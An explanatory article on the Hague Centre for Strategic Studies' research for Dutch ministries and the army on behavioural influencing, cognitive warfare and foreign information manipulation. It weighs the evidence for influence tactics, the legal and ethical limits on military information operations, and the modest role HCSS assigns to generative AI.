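# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies on AI-enabled information operations and cognitive warfare

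## What is the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and what do its key terms mean?

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch research institute that studies geopolitics, defence and security, largely for governments. Part of its work is about how states and armed groups use information to influence what people believe and do, how the Dutch armed forces might do the same, and how a society can protect itself. HCSS treats generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) as one tool of influence among several. Most of its writing on influence deals with older questions of psychology, law and military planning.

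Rob de Wijk founded the institute in 2007 with a small team of senior experts, according to *HCSS Annual Report 2025* (Willemsen, 2025). Paul Sinning is now executive director and Tim Sweijs is director of research. More than 25 researchers work there on subjects ranging from nuclear deterrence to critical raw materials and food, so reports on influence are a small share of its output, which passed 100 publications in 2025.

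HCSS lists contract research, research grants and its own projects as its sources of income. Six managers, including Sinning and Sweijs, own all the shares. The institute describes itself as independent, with no ties to a political party and no obligations to outside corporate or national interests. It submits its ethical practices to an external audit.

### Who pays, and what follows from that

HCSS's largest clients are Dutch public bodies. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Defence and the Dutch National Police make up the top income band in its 2025 client list, from 500,000 to 2 million (presumably euros). The US Department of Defence is one band lower, and Microsoft one below that. The bands are so wide that the top three clients could provide anywhere from about a quarter to about 85 per cent of the listed client income.

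HCSS's work on influence came mainly through the army, two ministries and the police. The Royal Netherlands Army commissioned the Platform Influencing Human Behaviour, a series of papers and meetings through which HCSS brings together academics and policymakers from several parts of Europe to discuss the ethical, legal and military limits of influencing people with information. For the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, HCSS carries out a research programme called PROGRESS with the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch institute for international relations. The theme of the programme's annual meeting on 26 November 2026 was AI (Willemsen, 2026, *AI op het wereldtoneel en verantwoord AI-gebruik centraal tijdens 'Dag van Progress'*). HCSS also produces a regular Strategic Monitor for the police, who commissioned a survey relevant to countermeasures as well.

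The army papers carry disclaimers. *Information-based behavioural influencing in the military context* (Boswinkel, Rademaker and Romansky, 2022) states that responsibility for its contents rests "solely with the authors" and that the paper should not be taken as an endorsement by the army. In later papers in the series, including those by Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker and by Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, the authors also accept sole responsibility for the contents.

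In contract research, the client usually has a large say in the choice of question, regardless of who is responsible for the text. An army that asks how to influence behaviour will get a paper on methods and legal obstacles. It has less reason to pay for a paper on whether doing so is worthwhile, although the Dutch army did commission one on measuring effects. HCSS also tells prospective clients that it values "close cooperation" with them throughout a project. This is ordinary practice for a contract researcher and does not show that any client changed a conclusion, but clients may have seen the argument before it was finished.

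The army papers are therefore good evidence of what the Dutch army wanted to know and what the experts HCSS consulted thought about it. They are weaker evidence that a given technique works, which is better tested with experiments or field data, and they cannot show that the army adopted anything. Some authors claim no more than this. Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker, for example, aim to advance discussion of ethical and legal dilemmas, not to resolve them.

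### From norms to future war

The relevant work began in 2020 with a study of norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave, as a way to restrain hostile influence. In March 2021, Klonowska and Bekkers found that operations aimed at behaviour were a sideline in the Dutch armed forces, or that people misunderstood them as separate from physical force. The army series followed, starting with *Weapons of mass influence*. For the second paper, Boswinkel, Rademaker and Romansky asked participants to brainstorm about the military uses of information. Later papers covered law, ethics and measurement.

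HCSS broadened its work on the subject in 2025. Benedetta Girardi wrote a policy brief on foreign information manipulation in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and Laura Jasper wrote a companion brief on how the two regions could cooperate against it. That year HCSS also launched On Future War, a programme whose subjects include autonomous systems, AI-enabled targeting, drone swarms, space security, information manipulation and cognitive warfare.

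The army papers cover what the Dutch side may do to others. The 2025 briefs turn to what others are doing to Europe and its partners, and the vocabulary changes with the subject.

### The vocabulary

HCSS defines behavioural influencing as purposefully altering people's behaviour by targeting their knowledge, beliefs and emotions. It includes deceiving an enemy, managing the morale of troops and shaping public opinion. The Dutch armed forces call such tactics information manoeuvre. Both terms can describe what one's own army does, whereas the European Union's term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), covers only acts by foreign actors or their proxies. If the Dutch made a deceptive broadcast urging Russian soldiers to desert, they would call it information manoeuvre, but Russia would consider it foreign manipulation.

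The table gives one example of each basic term. The Syria, Mozambique and Taiwan examples come from Krewson (2025), *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, and the others are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operation | An organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, openly or covertly | Russian media, diplomats and troll farms cast doubt on the chemical attack at Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013 |
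| Behavioural influencing | Purposefully changing people's behaviour by targeting their knowledge, beliefs and emotions | Leaflets persuade enemy soldiers that surrender is safe |
| Information manoeuvre | The Dutch armed forces' name for using information to gain a military advantage | A brigade sends false radio traffic so that the enemy expects an attack elsewhere |
| Cognitive warfare | Hostile action aimed at how people perceive, reason and decide (disputed) | Between 2019 and 2021 insurgents in northern Mozambique used fabricated footage and false territorial claims to empty towns before attacking them |
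| Hybrid threat | Hostile action that combines military and civilian means and stays below the threshold of armed conflict | A state holds threatening naval exercises near a port while its hackers disable the port's computers |
| Disinformation | False or misleading content spread with intent to deceive | A forged ministry letter announces conscription |
| FIMI | Manipulative information activity by or for foreign actors | A system built by the Chinese company GoLaxy recommended narratives to weaken Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party in the 2024 elections |
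| Norm | A shared expectation about how states should behave, which need not be law | States expect one another not to tamper with vote counts |
| Resilience | A society's ability to absorb a hostile act and keep functioning | Polling stations switch to paper lists during a cyberattack and stay open |
| Generative AI | Models that produce text, images, audio or video on request | A model writes one political message in fifty versions for fifty audiences |

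HCSS makes little use of the term "cognitive warfare". In Willemsen's annual report for 2025, "FIMI" occurs ten times on the single page that presents the two briefs, and "hybrid threat" occurs at least six times across the report. "Cognitive warfare" appears in the description of the *On Future War* programme and in the notice for *De Oorlog van Morgen* (The War of Tomorrow), a book by Sweijs and Martijn Kitzen. None of these passages contains "behavioural influencing", a term from the army series. The menu of HCSS's website has a heading for hybrid threats but none for cognitive warfare. Even the description of *On Future War* groups disinformation with cyberattacks, economic coercion and covert operations as "sub-threshold activities".

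Word counts from an annual report are a crude measure because one publication can dominate them, as the FIMI page does. HCSS also does not avoid the term "cognitive warfare". It co-hosted the launch of *Cognitive Warfare*, a book by the philosopher Adam Henschke, where HCSS analyst Sofia Romansky introduced the discussion. Still, cognitive warfare looks more like one of the subjects HCSS covers than a concept its analysis depends on.

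### The dispute over cognitive warfare

The strongest institutional backing for the concept comes from NATO. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 Chief Scientist's report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization, describes it as a distinct challenge whose goal is to exploit how the mind works to disrupt or steer human decisions. NATO already had terms for related activities. Psychological operations are planned communications that aim to change the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of approved audiences. Information operations coordinate military activities that affect an adversary's will, understanding and capability. The report presents cognitive warfare as broader than either. It may use any means, need not have a specific audience, and can be waged without knowing what change in behaviour will result. It is also more than a military problem, and often serves to create chaos below the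 threshold of armed conflict.

The report traces cognitive warfare back to the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and credits technology with extending its reach. It acknowledges that the literature offers various definitions and that NATO does not recognise cognition as a domain of operations alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The report is not an official NATO position, but the research behind it comprised 20 activities involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries.

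Krewson, the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, distinguishes it from hybrid warfare by its target. A hybrid campaign coordinates several instruments of power, including information. Cognitive warfare targets human and machine cognition, whatever the instrument.

If an operation needs neither a particular audience nor a foreseen result, it is hard to say what would count as failure or which hostile acts fall outside this broad concept. In the case of Ghouta, for example, Krewson presents the American retreat from strikes on Syria as a success for Russia's campaign of doubt, but gives a sequence of events and little evidence that the campaign caused the retreat. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* warns against inferring what happened in the minds of a target population from a pattern of hostile activity. Krewson also writes that logic drives only 2–15 per cent of human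 thinking and that emotion, instinct and unconscious processes influence the remaining 85–90 per cent. Krewson concedes that these figures are disputed, and they are also inconsistent, since 2 per cent would leave 98.

Frank Hoffman, formerly of the US National Defense University, surveyed the field in *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) and found "no common understanding" of the term "cognitive warfare", more than a decade after China's People's Liberation Army introduced it. He also found no agreement that a cognitive domain exists. François du Cluzel, a French officer and early advocate of the concept, had proposed that psychological warfare changes what people think, while cognitive warfare changes how they think. Hoffman doubts whether that distinction is valid or useful.

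Hoffman's own definition changes over the course of the article, which shows how unsettled the term is. His first version covers "targeted and tailored messages" and other nonviolent methods used against decision-makers or a population. That wording would seem to exclude an untargeted flood of contradictory stories, which the NATO scientists would count as cognitive warfare. By the end, he has revised the definition to include improving the decisions of one's own side, which brings in brain-computer interfaces and the training of commanders. He still wants to keep the idea. He likes the word "cognitive" because it points to the target, but he is less fond of "warfare" and thinks the Chinese term, "cognitive domain operations", is better. He finds the older word "subversion" too narrow, because China and Russia also target military commanders in wartime.

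Matt Armstrong, a former governor of the US agency that oversaw American international broadcasting, replied within days. The republished version, *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (Armstrong, 2026), argues that "cognitive warfare" is a new name for political warfare. The American diplomat George Kennan defined political warfare in 1948 as the use of every means short of war to reach national objectives, from alliances and economic aid to covert support for resistance groups. Armstrong sees influencing minds as only a means to a political result. In his view, calling the problem warfare assigns it to the armed forces, who arrive after the adversary has shaped the situation.

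The point about militarisation applies to Hoffman's survey, which focuses on military doctrine. It applies less to the NATO scientists, who call for a response from the whole of government and society. Armstrong's alternative is no easier to use than the category he rejects, because it is broad enough to include the Marshall Plan.

The argument continued through 2026. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Girodano (2026) defends the concept as more than psychological operations "with better tools", though he has taken part in NATO's studies since 2018 and is not a neutral judge. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) concedes that the general idea is centuries old, but argues that a definition covering both a Roman general's rumours and a Cold War disinformation campaign is too broad to be useful to a modern military. Xu (2026) still finds the concept "inconsistently defined" and proposes a unified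 definition and measurable signs of cognitive advantage. Hoffman's answer to the narrow question of whether a common understanding exists has therefore held up.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "cognitive warfare" for two activities. As *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* sets out, some writers mean influence on beliefs, attitudes and narratives. Others, closer to NATO usage, also mean wearing down the ability to decide at all, by overloading attention, exploiting stress or slowing a commander's decisions. HCSS's term "behavioural influencing" is closer to the first meaning. It also requires a purpose, which makes it narrower than NATO's concept and easier to test, because one can check whether the targets did what the influencer wanted.

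## What did HCSS tell the Dutch army about influencing behaviour?

In the first two papers of the Platform Influencing Human Behaviour, both from 2022, HCSS told the Dutch army that armed forces have few reliable ways to check whether an influence campaign changed anyone's behaviour. It also gave the army a list of tactics and advised it to tell the truth in almost all circumstances. The 2023 papers covered ethics and law, particularly Dutch rules that make it hard for the army even to prepare for influence operations.

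### Nine tactics

*Weapons of mass influence* (Boswinkel, Finlayson et al., 2022) begins with how people process information. It uses a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Nobody has time to reason through everything, so people rely on rules of thumb, which produce predictable errors. For example, when people hear about a tidy person who loves books, they tend to think of a librarian rather than a farmer, although there are far more farmers. Someone trying to influence an audience can exploit these shortcuts or, if the argument is good, try to make the audience think harder.

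The paper sorts nine tactics into three groups, expanding a list by Cassandra Brooker of the Australian Army Research Centre. "Exploit" tactics use what is already there, "manipulate" tactics rearrange or select information, and "distort" tactics create a new picture of reality.

| Group | Tactic | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Emotional appeal | Emotions spread quickly and can discourage analysis | The Leave campaign promised to "take back control" in the 2016 Brexit referendum |
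| Exploit | Social contagion | People copy members of their own group | Arab Spring protesters broadcast their demonstrations online in 2011, and others joined in |
| Exploit | Appeal to authority | People trust leaders and well-known figures | A Dutch intensive-care doctor worked with an Instagram influencer to promote Covid measures |
| Manipulate | Repeated exposure | Familiar claims seem truer | Donald Trump repeated false claims about rising crime |
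| Manipulate | Sequence manipulation | People give more weight to what they see first | Far-right groups pushed conspiracy websites up Google's rankings |
| Manipulate | Microtargeting | Each message matches what its recipient already believes | Germany's Free Democrats sent contradictory messages to different voters in 2021 |
| Manipulate | Media agenda-setting | Heavy coverage makes an issue seem important | The Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram feeds dramatic material to journalists |
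| Distort | Narrative persuasion | People absorbed in a story argue back less | American journalists told the stories of Syrian refugees to reduce prejudice |
| Distort | Disinformation | People often cannot tell true from false | France and Russia ran rival campaigns before the 2020 election in the Central African Republic |

Boswinkel and colleagues write that these tactics "have proven effective", but many of the cases show only that someone used a tactic and that a convenient result followed. In the Trump case, the evidence is a November 2016 survey in which most American voters said crime had got worse since 2008, although violent crime had fallen by 19 per cent and property crime by 23 per cent. A single survey cannot separate the effect of Trump's claims from that of television news, which Boswinkel and colleagues blame for exaggerated fear of crime. The case also opens with "American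 carnage", a phrase from Trump's inaugural address in January 2017, two months after the survey.

The experiments HCSS cites are better evidence, and some show that attempts to influence people can fail or backfire. Pictures of car crashes produced strong brain responses in viewers but did not make them drive more safely, because they stopped paying attention to the message. Attacks on a political opponent can help the opponent if they come too often in a short time. HCSS finds no comprehensive studies that prove microtargeting works, yet ends the passage by calling it "ever more powerful".

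HCSS is more careful about what influence can achieve overall. A campaign is unlikely to reverse a firmly held view, but it has a better chance with people who have no strong opinion yet or already lean towards the view it promotes. What works on a Western audience may fail completely in East Asia.

### The 2022 workshop

For the second paper, Boswinkel and colleagues asked experts which methods they would choose. The 22 participants had military and civilian backgrounds and came from the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They worked through three scenarios, fictional or historical, in which NATO was assembling forces. The scenarios had six audiences, some on NATO or EU territory and some outside it. Five were civilian, though not necessarily friendly. HCSS told the participants to set aside legal, ethical and moral objections as far as they could.

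Participants chose from 27 capabilities in eight sectors, from conversations with local people to jamming satellite navigation. Several options allowed lying, such as giving soldiers false news about their friends and family.

They chose most often from two sectors, military public affairs and engagement. Their favourite capabilities were narrative persuasion, meaning a convincing story that supports the operation, and meetings with influencers, who could be religious leaders as well as social media figures. The story usually came first, and influencers were the quickest way to spread it.

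Participants chose electronic warfare and cyber operations less often, although they thought these would work. They considered such methods controversial to use against civilians and difficult to combine with a friendly message. Before a conflict starts, an opponent might also see jamming or hacking as an attack.

Suppose a force wants to cut people's access to phones, websites and broadcasts so that a hostile actor cannot reach them, but also wants the same people to help build a network for open dialogue with hostile forces. Each idea makes sense on its own, but the paper doubts that they can be combined. People who have just been cut off have little reason to believe a message about openness, and they have also lost the means of holding the dialogue. Boswinkel and colleagues preferred to leave the channels open and explain the military cooperation through influencers and direct contact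 with the population. The best messengers would be people whom the audience sees as neutral and who spread the message voluntarily. The paper does not discuss the drawback that the hostile actor can go on using the same channels.

HCSS did not measure effects on any audience, so the results show only what European experts were comfortable with in 2022. The numbers were small, with no capability chosen more than eight times. Boswinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' backgrounds may have biased them against electronic and cyber methods. The choice of audiences probably did too, because participants objected less to these methods when the target was an enemy force, and five of the six audiences were civilian. A workshop with five military audiences might have produced a different ranking.

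The instruction to ignore ethics does not seem to have fully worked either, since participants still rejected methods as controversial. Given this caution, Boswinkel and colleagues want the army to have clearer legal and ethical boundaries, because planners who do not know the limits will avoid useful options for fear of public condemnation.

HCSS also warns that Western ideas about influence come largely from missions such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the aim was to win over the population. Methods that armies avoided in those missions might become more acceptable in a war for national survival.

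### Truth and falsehood

Participants preferred true messages partly because they are easier to control. An opponent can disprove a lie, which disrupts the plan and makes the force lose its legitimacy. A local lie can also spread worldwide on social media, where someone is likely to expose it. The workshop paper therefore accepts false information only against enemy forces, in tactical operations with very short-term goals, and where the flow of information is highly restricted.

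This is hard to reconcile with the first paper, which explains at length why falsehoods can succeed. Repetition makes a claim more believable even when it contradicts what people know, and false claims are harder to spot when they have many likes or shares. The workshop paper acknowledges the tension in a footnote but does not resolve it.

Much of the disagreement arises because the psychological research and the workshop participants address different questions. The research concerns whether people believe a false claim, while the participants were asking whether a democracy could withstand being caught making one. Exposure matters less to a government that does not depend on being believed. Russia's defence ministry said its air strikes in Syria were aimed at Islamic State, and Boswinkel and colleagues count this as a Russian success even though local reporting showed that the strikes were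 hitting other rebel groups.

The Central African case supports the caution expressed at the workshop. France's campaign came to light, and French and Russian accounts tried to expose each other. At an expert session for the first paper in November 2021, participants had already said that disinformation was unethical and off-limits, and pointed out that NATO doctrine is based on credibility and accountability.

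Even so, nobody has tested the workshop's narrow exception. The first paper's clearest example of a lie that worked tactically meets only some of the exception's conditions. Families of Ukrainian soldiers received false reports that the soldiers had died, and the resulting calls and texts revealed the soldiers' locations, which let the enemy target them. The goal was tactical and immediate, but the people deceived were civilians.

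### The problem of measuring effects

The Ukrainian example, from a study by the American think tank RAND, is unusual because the result was visible. The same study quotes a senior Taiwanese official who said that disinformation used up policymakers' time because they had to respond to every false story. Boswinkel and colleagues find little proof of larger effects, such as a change in an election result. Official assessments of Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum were inconclusive about effects or avoided the question.

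Analysts have relied on poor substitutes for evidence of influence. Some took Russia's growing spending on its news channel Russia Today as a sign that the channel was succeeding, but spending shows only what Moscow hoped for. Views, clicks and likes are better evidence that people saw a message, but they don't show that anyone's attitude or behaviour changed.

An army could test surrender leaflets by dropping them in one district but not in a similar district nearby, then counting deserters in both. This is the right kind of test because it has a comparison group and a behaviour to count. But soldiers in the two districts may talk to each other, one district may come under heavier fire, and the army may not be able to get reliable numbers. The army must also decide how large an effect counts as success, since a shift of 1 per cent can decide an election but the desertion of 1 per cent of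 a brigade may make no difference.

Under the first paper's checklist, planners should establish a baseline, choose indicators in advance and test the intervention, if possible in a randomised controlled trial. The workshop paper recommends trying a tactic on a small scale and expanding it if it works. Both approaches are sensible, but many missions are too short for them. Participants estimated that studying an audience takes from a few weeks to a year and a half, and information often has an effect only after long exposure. A small trial may also miss a backlash that appears only when a campaign becomes widely known.

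### Manipulation and consent

In 2023, HCSS published seven papers by outside experts under the title *Information-based behavioural influencing and Western practice*. According to HCSS's summaries, Pontus Winther and Per-Erik Nilsson warned that Ukrainian civilians who report enemy movements by smartphone may lose their legal protection from attack. Yannick Smits proposed studying how an audience talks about its own identity, to predict its response and measure the effects afterwards. Three researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, found that people still disagreed about what information manoeuvre includes, especially about using information as a weapon. A later paper for the platform, by Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, covers emerging technologies.

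The series opened with *Deception as the Way of Warfare* (Pijpers and Ducheine, 2023), which distinguishes three kinds of influence. Persuasion leaves the target free to make a willing choice. Coercion makes the target choose consciously but unwillingly. Manipulation works below conscious awareness and bypasses the target's own decision-making. To manipulate a population, an influencer raises a divisive issue and then makes it hard for people to check what they hear, for instance by overwhelming them with data or giving them too little time. People then fall back on biased snap judgements.

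The categories are clearly defined but difficult to apply. Pijpers and Ducheine treat "take back control" as an example of the manipulative mechanism. Yet British voters heard the slogan from known politicians in an open campaign, where opponents were free to answer it, so it could equally be persuasion by emotional means. The 419 Twitter accounts that they say Russia ran under false British identities are a much clearer case of manipulation.

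In *Behavioural influence interventions in the information environment*, another paper in the series, Korteling, Cadet and Hof argue that information warfare can exploit cognitive biases. They want to develop a full method for doing so that includes procedures, support tools and ways to manage risk, and that respects democratic, legal and ethical principles. It is not obvious that this is possible, since people cannot agree to a technique that works because they do not notice it.

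In *Balancing act*, Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker (2023) raise the same difficulty. They cite Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means, and the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld's view that following it requires the person's actual consent. Targets of influence operations usually do not know that anyone is influencing them. The paper leaves the problem open.

For that paper, HCSS interviewed military practitioners from the same five countries as in the workshop. It then held an expert session in April 2023 at an army barracks in Schaarsbergen, where participants discussed four fictional missions. In one, a brigade in eastern Europe plans to spread a rumour that it will capture the leaders of an armed group, and to have children hand out flyers. Jasper and colleagues assess the plan with three principles from just war theory, the traditional ethics of armed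 conflict:

- **Distinction** requires a force to separate combatants from civilians. An influence operation often targets a whole population, so the authors conclude that the separation is neither possible nor necessary when no physical force is involved.
- **Proportionality** weighs the harm against the military advantage. Influence looks milder than bombing, but a rumour can lead to violence that nobody planned, and poor measurement makes the harm hard to estimate.
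- **Necessity** allows only the minimum force needed. Influence may pass this test if the alternative is lethal.

The argument on distinction is the weakest of these. Civilians are protected because they are not part of the fighting, and a child with a military flyer can become a target even if the flyer is harmless. HCSS does call using children a clear clash between military and personal ethics, but notes that Western forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia also reached parents through their children, for example by organising football matches.

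They also suggest using domestic public support as a guide to whether a foreign operation is ethical. That is a poor test for secret operations, which the public cannot judge. A majority at home may also approve of harming people abroad. They observe that the public seems to object more to character assassination than to killing, which shows how unreliable such reactions can be.

### The legal objections

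The Dutch government wants more from its forces than the law seems to allow. Its *Defence Vision 2035* envisages armed forces that may use information as a weapon "at an early stage and offensively where necessary". Pijpers and Ducheine call this a paradox, because the Netherlands uses its armed forces less as the opportunities online grow.

HCSS traces part of this to how Dutch agencies divide their work. The armed forces traditionally act against armed attack or on missions abroad, and the police enforce the law at home. Most hostile influence comes from abroad but involves no force, so it falls to the intelligence services, which have the authority to act but too few people. As a partial solution, military personnel work in Cyber Mission Teams under the intelligence services' mandate.

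The larger problem is preparation. In *Information manoeuvre and the Netherlands armed forces*, Ducheine, Pijpers and Pouw (2023) explain that the army needs an assigned task, a government order and a legal authority before it may infringe citizens' rights. Collecting personal data from social media can infringe those rights, even when it is done for training. Whether the army has the authority depends on the phase.

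| Phase | What the army is doing | Authority to infringe privacy |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness | Training without a particular mission | No specific Dutch law provides it, and data protection rules apply in full |
| Mission-specific readiness | Preparing after the government has decided to deploy | The decision and its basis in international law can provide it |
| Deployment | Operating abroad | A UN resolution, self-defence or the host state's consent can provide it |

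In their HCSS paper, Pijpers and Ducheine write that the army cannot rely on its mission mandate while preparing for that mission. In the chapter with Pouw, they accept this once the government has decided to deploy, provided that the mission has a specific legal basis. If the chapter is right, the gap is smaller than the HCSS paper suggests and mainly affects general training and the period before the government decides to deploy.

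That period matters in another of the fictional missions, where a brigade expects parliament to approve a deployment to the western Balkans in a month. The brigade wants to start influencing people there two weeks before it leaves, which is before parliament has voted. Participants agreed that an early start was useful, but their countries differed on whether it was legal. According to Jasper and colleagues, the Belgian influence unit may do such work without its intelligence agency, while Dutch data protection law is an obstacle for the Dutch.

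The main proposal in the HCSS papers is to change how the Netherlands applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The regulation allows exemptions for defence and national security. Pijpers and Ducheine write that the Baltic states use these exemptions, while Germany and the Netherlands gave them up. They consider the Dutch choice idealistic and "blind to realistic geopolitical consequences".

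Restoring the exemptions would solve only part of the problem. The Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights also protect privacy, and both require a legal basis for any interference. As Ducheine and colleagues point out, no Dutch law gives the army authority to interfere with privacy for general readiness, and the ministerial decree that assigns its commanders their tasks does not provide it either. Parliament would probably have to pass a law that states what the army may collect, about whom and for how long. The HCSS papers make a good case that soldiers need realistic training, but they do not work out what such a law should contain.

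Another objection is that it is unclear which rules apply to operations in the "grey zone" between peace and war. Jasper and colleagues report several possible answers. States could recognise different types of warfare, including influence, or experts could write a manual like the Tallinn Manual, which explains how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Others might argue that the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention already suffice, or that the legal gap is useful. The Netherlands leans towards requiring a legal basis for any action, while Belgium tends to allow whatever the law does not forbid.

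At one point, HCSS suggests that using influence to interfere in another state's politics could be an act of war. This goes too far, because interference can break international law without being an armed attack, and most influence operations involve no force. The distinction matters because a state that suffers an armed attack has the right to defend itself by force.

The legal papers agree partly because they share an author. Pijpers, a Dutch army colonel, co-wrote both the HCSS paper and the chapter with Pouw, and Jasper and colleagues based their legal framework on a speech he gave. Ducheine, his co-author on both, is a brigadier-general and a legal adviser to the army. Both men are experts, but they are arguing for wider powers for their own organisation.

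## What does HCSS say AI changes in influence operations?

HCSS says AI makes influence operations larger, wider in reach and more sophisticated, but offers little evidence of its own for this. The campaigns it describes rely mostly on state media, fake websites, money and local allies, none of which requires generative AI.

### Who manipulates whom, and how

*FIMI in Focus* (Girardi, 2025) compares foreign manipulation in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Australian embassy in the Netherlands helped pay for the brief. Girardi focuses on China and Russia but notes that Iran, North Korea, terrorist groups and companies for hire are active too, and that democracies also use information to influence others.

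In the Indo-Pacific, China wants to isolate Taiwan, promote its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and weaken alliances that restrict it. It spreads false stories about Taiwan's government, especially around elections, and reaches Chinese communities abroad through the messaging app WeChat. Researchers in Australia have avoided sensitive subjects for fear of losing funding or access to China. In the Netherlands, Chinese-language outlets such as China Times and Holland One publish coverage favourable to China and often play down or leave out human rights abuses.

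Russia is less active in Asia, although a Japanese-language edition of its news outlet Sputnik promotes Russia's position in the Kuril Islands dispute. In Europe, it tries to divide NATO and reduce support for Ukraine. After the EU banned Russian state media, Russia stepped up its efforts on Telegram, X and TikTok. It also tried to influence Moldova's 2024 elections with secret money transfers and large numbers of social media posts.

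Some of Girardi's examples do not fit the definition of information manipulation well. China restricted imports of Australian coal, wine, barley and lobsters after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. That was economic pressure, and it required no false or misleading information. Counting it as information manipulation makes manipulation look more powerful than the evidence shows.

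The Russian campaign Doppelganger is a better example. Investigators linked it to Russian companies and advertising firms. The operators cloned the websites of real news organisations, so readers who followed a link would see what looked like a familiar outlet. They published in French, English and German, and used social media to reach readers. The content played on existing political divisions and aimed to weaken support for Ukraine. Girardi does not say how many people read it or whether it changed anyone's mind. Nothing in the account depends on AI. A language model could write such articles faster, but someone would still have to get people to click on them.

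The EU's diplomatic service detected 540 incidents of foreign manipulation worldwide in 2025, according to China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*. The count shows that such activity is common, but not how many incidents worked.

### Domestic helpers

Girardi finds similar weaknesses in both regions. Platforms are poorly regulated, many people are tired of democratic politics, and some universities depend on outside money. Media from the home country can exploit a diaspora's feeling that it does not belong. Trust in news organisations and public institutions has also fallen in several countries. Girardi blames this primarily on local political actors, so foreign campaigns often exploit damage those actors have already done.

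In *Building Bridges*, Jasper (2025) warns that people carry out "foreign" interference from within national borders as well as from outside them. Girardi's examples include Brat za Brata, a pro-Russian organisation in Slovakia that the Kremlin used to spread anti-Western propaganda. The evidence is weaker for Poland's 2025 presidential election, where Girardi reports only "possible coordination" between Russia and local extremists.

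This makes the word "foreign" hard to apply. A Slovak activist might repeat a Russian claim because he believes it. The claim came from abroad, but the activist is a citizen expressing a political opinion. To call this foreign interference, a government would need evidence of payment, instructions or other coordination. Otherwise it could use the term against domestic opponents who happen to agree with Moscow.

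### What HCSS attributes to AI

Girardi devotes one sentence to AI's effect on these campaigns, writing that AI, data analytics and social media together create "unprecedented capabilities". Girardi cites a 2023 study of emerging threats from language models by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford. *Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same study for its main claim about language models, so the two HCSS publications do not independently confirm each other.

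Jasper and colleagues write that using language models to create content could make influence operations more effective, and more dangerous when foreign actors run them, particularly because the models' use is hard to detect. But an article that passes as human work may still not convince anyone.

The same problem arises with deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip circulated in which the pro-EU candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. This was during the legal silence period, when the media could do little to rebut it. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, cite the case as a well-known example of the danger. They also reviewed the research and found the evidence of harm from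 generative AI in such campaigns inconclusive and contested.

On the **choice of targets**, Jasper writes that AI and microtargeting make campaigns more sophisticated, but gives no example. HCSS had found no comprehensive proof in 2022 that microtargeting works. *Start with the End* says that network analysis can identify the people who pass information to many others, and that predictive models can forecast how an audience will behave. The paper proposes these tools mainly for measuring a campaign, but a planner could also use network analysis to decide whom to approach.

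HCSS says least about **distribution**. It associates AI with greater scale and reach, but doesn't explain whether AI would run fake accounts, time posts or exploit platforms' recommendation systems. The campaigns in Girardi's brief spread through ordinary social media, news outlets and local partners.

None of these publications explains how AI would help to **deceive decision-makers**, such as ministers or commanders. The most detailed example of deception in *Start with the End* involves a radio, a drone and a sheet of paper.

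HCSS analyst Sofia Romansky said in 2025 that AI also creates new vulnerabilities within societies. Dependence on foreign technology may be one of them. De Cuijper (2026), in *Strategische Vragen*, summarises a podcast with HCSS's Paul Verhagen and Roy Lindelauf, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. The summary describes Europe's reliance on American technology as a weakness and suggests that the digital infrastructure that society and the armed forces depend on may be a bigger challenge than military AI.

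The two 2025 briefs draw on published work, and the 2023 paper *Start with the End* draws on desk research and expert sessions. None of the three reports an experiment with generated text or deepfakes. Much of HCSS's work on AI concerns weapons and military decisions rather than influence operations. HCSS served for two years as secretariat to an international commission on the responsible military use of AI, and the Dutch prime minister presented the commission's report at the United Nations in 2025, as Willemsen records.

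### Measuring influence with and without AI

*Start with the End* is mainly about how an army can tell whether an influence operation worked. It advises planners to start with the behaviour they want and, like the 2022 checklist, calls for a baseline. Changes in beliefs or emotions matter little unless they lead to useful behaviour.

Jasper and colleagues compare several ways to measure a change:

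- **Randomised trials**, which HCSS had already recommended in 2022, give the strongest evidence but are hard to run in a war.
- **Difference-in-difference** compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar group that planners select without randomisation.
- **Before-and-after comparison** follows one audience and needs no second group. It is cheap, but other events may explain the result.
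- **Simulation** estimates how an audience might respond when the army has no access to data about it.

The paper pairs each method with a source of data, such as interviews, social media or sensors. It then assesses each pair by its flexibility, cost, access to data, and the time and expertise it requires.

In a fictional example, a brigade has 36 hours before an enemy division attacks across a river with three bridges. The brigade has placed explosives on all three, but wants the enemy to concentrate at bridge A. It tells local people that A is safe to cross, sends an unencrypted radio message saying that the other two will be blown up, and has a drone drop a defence plan for an attack at those two. It also positions its main force further south. The brigade then checks whether the division has moved towards A.

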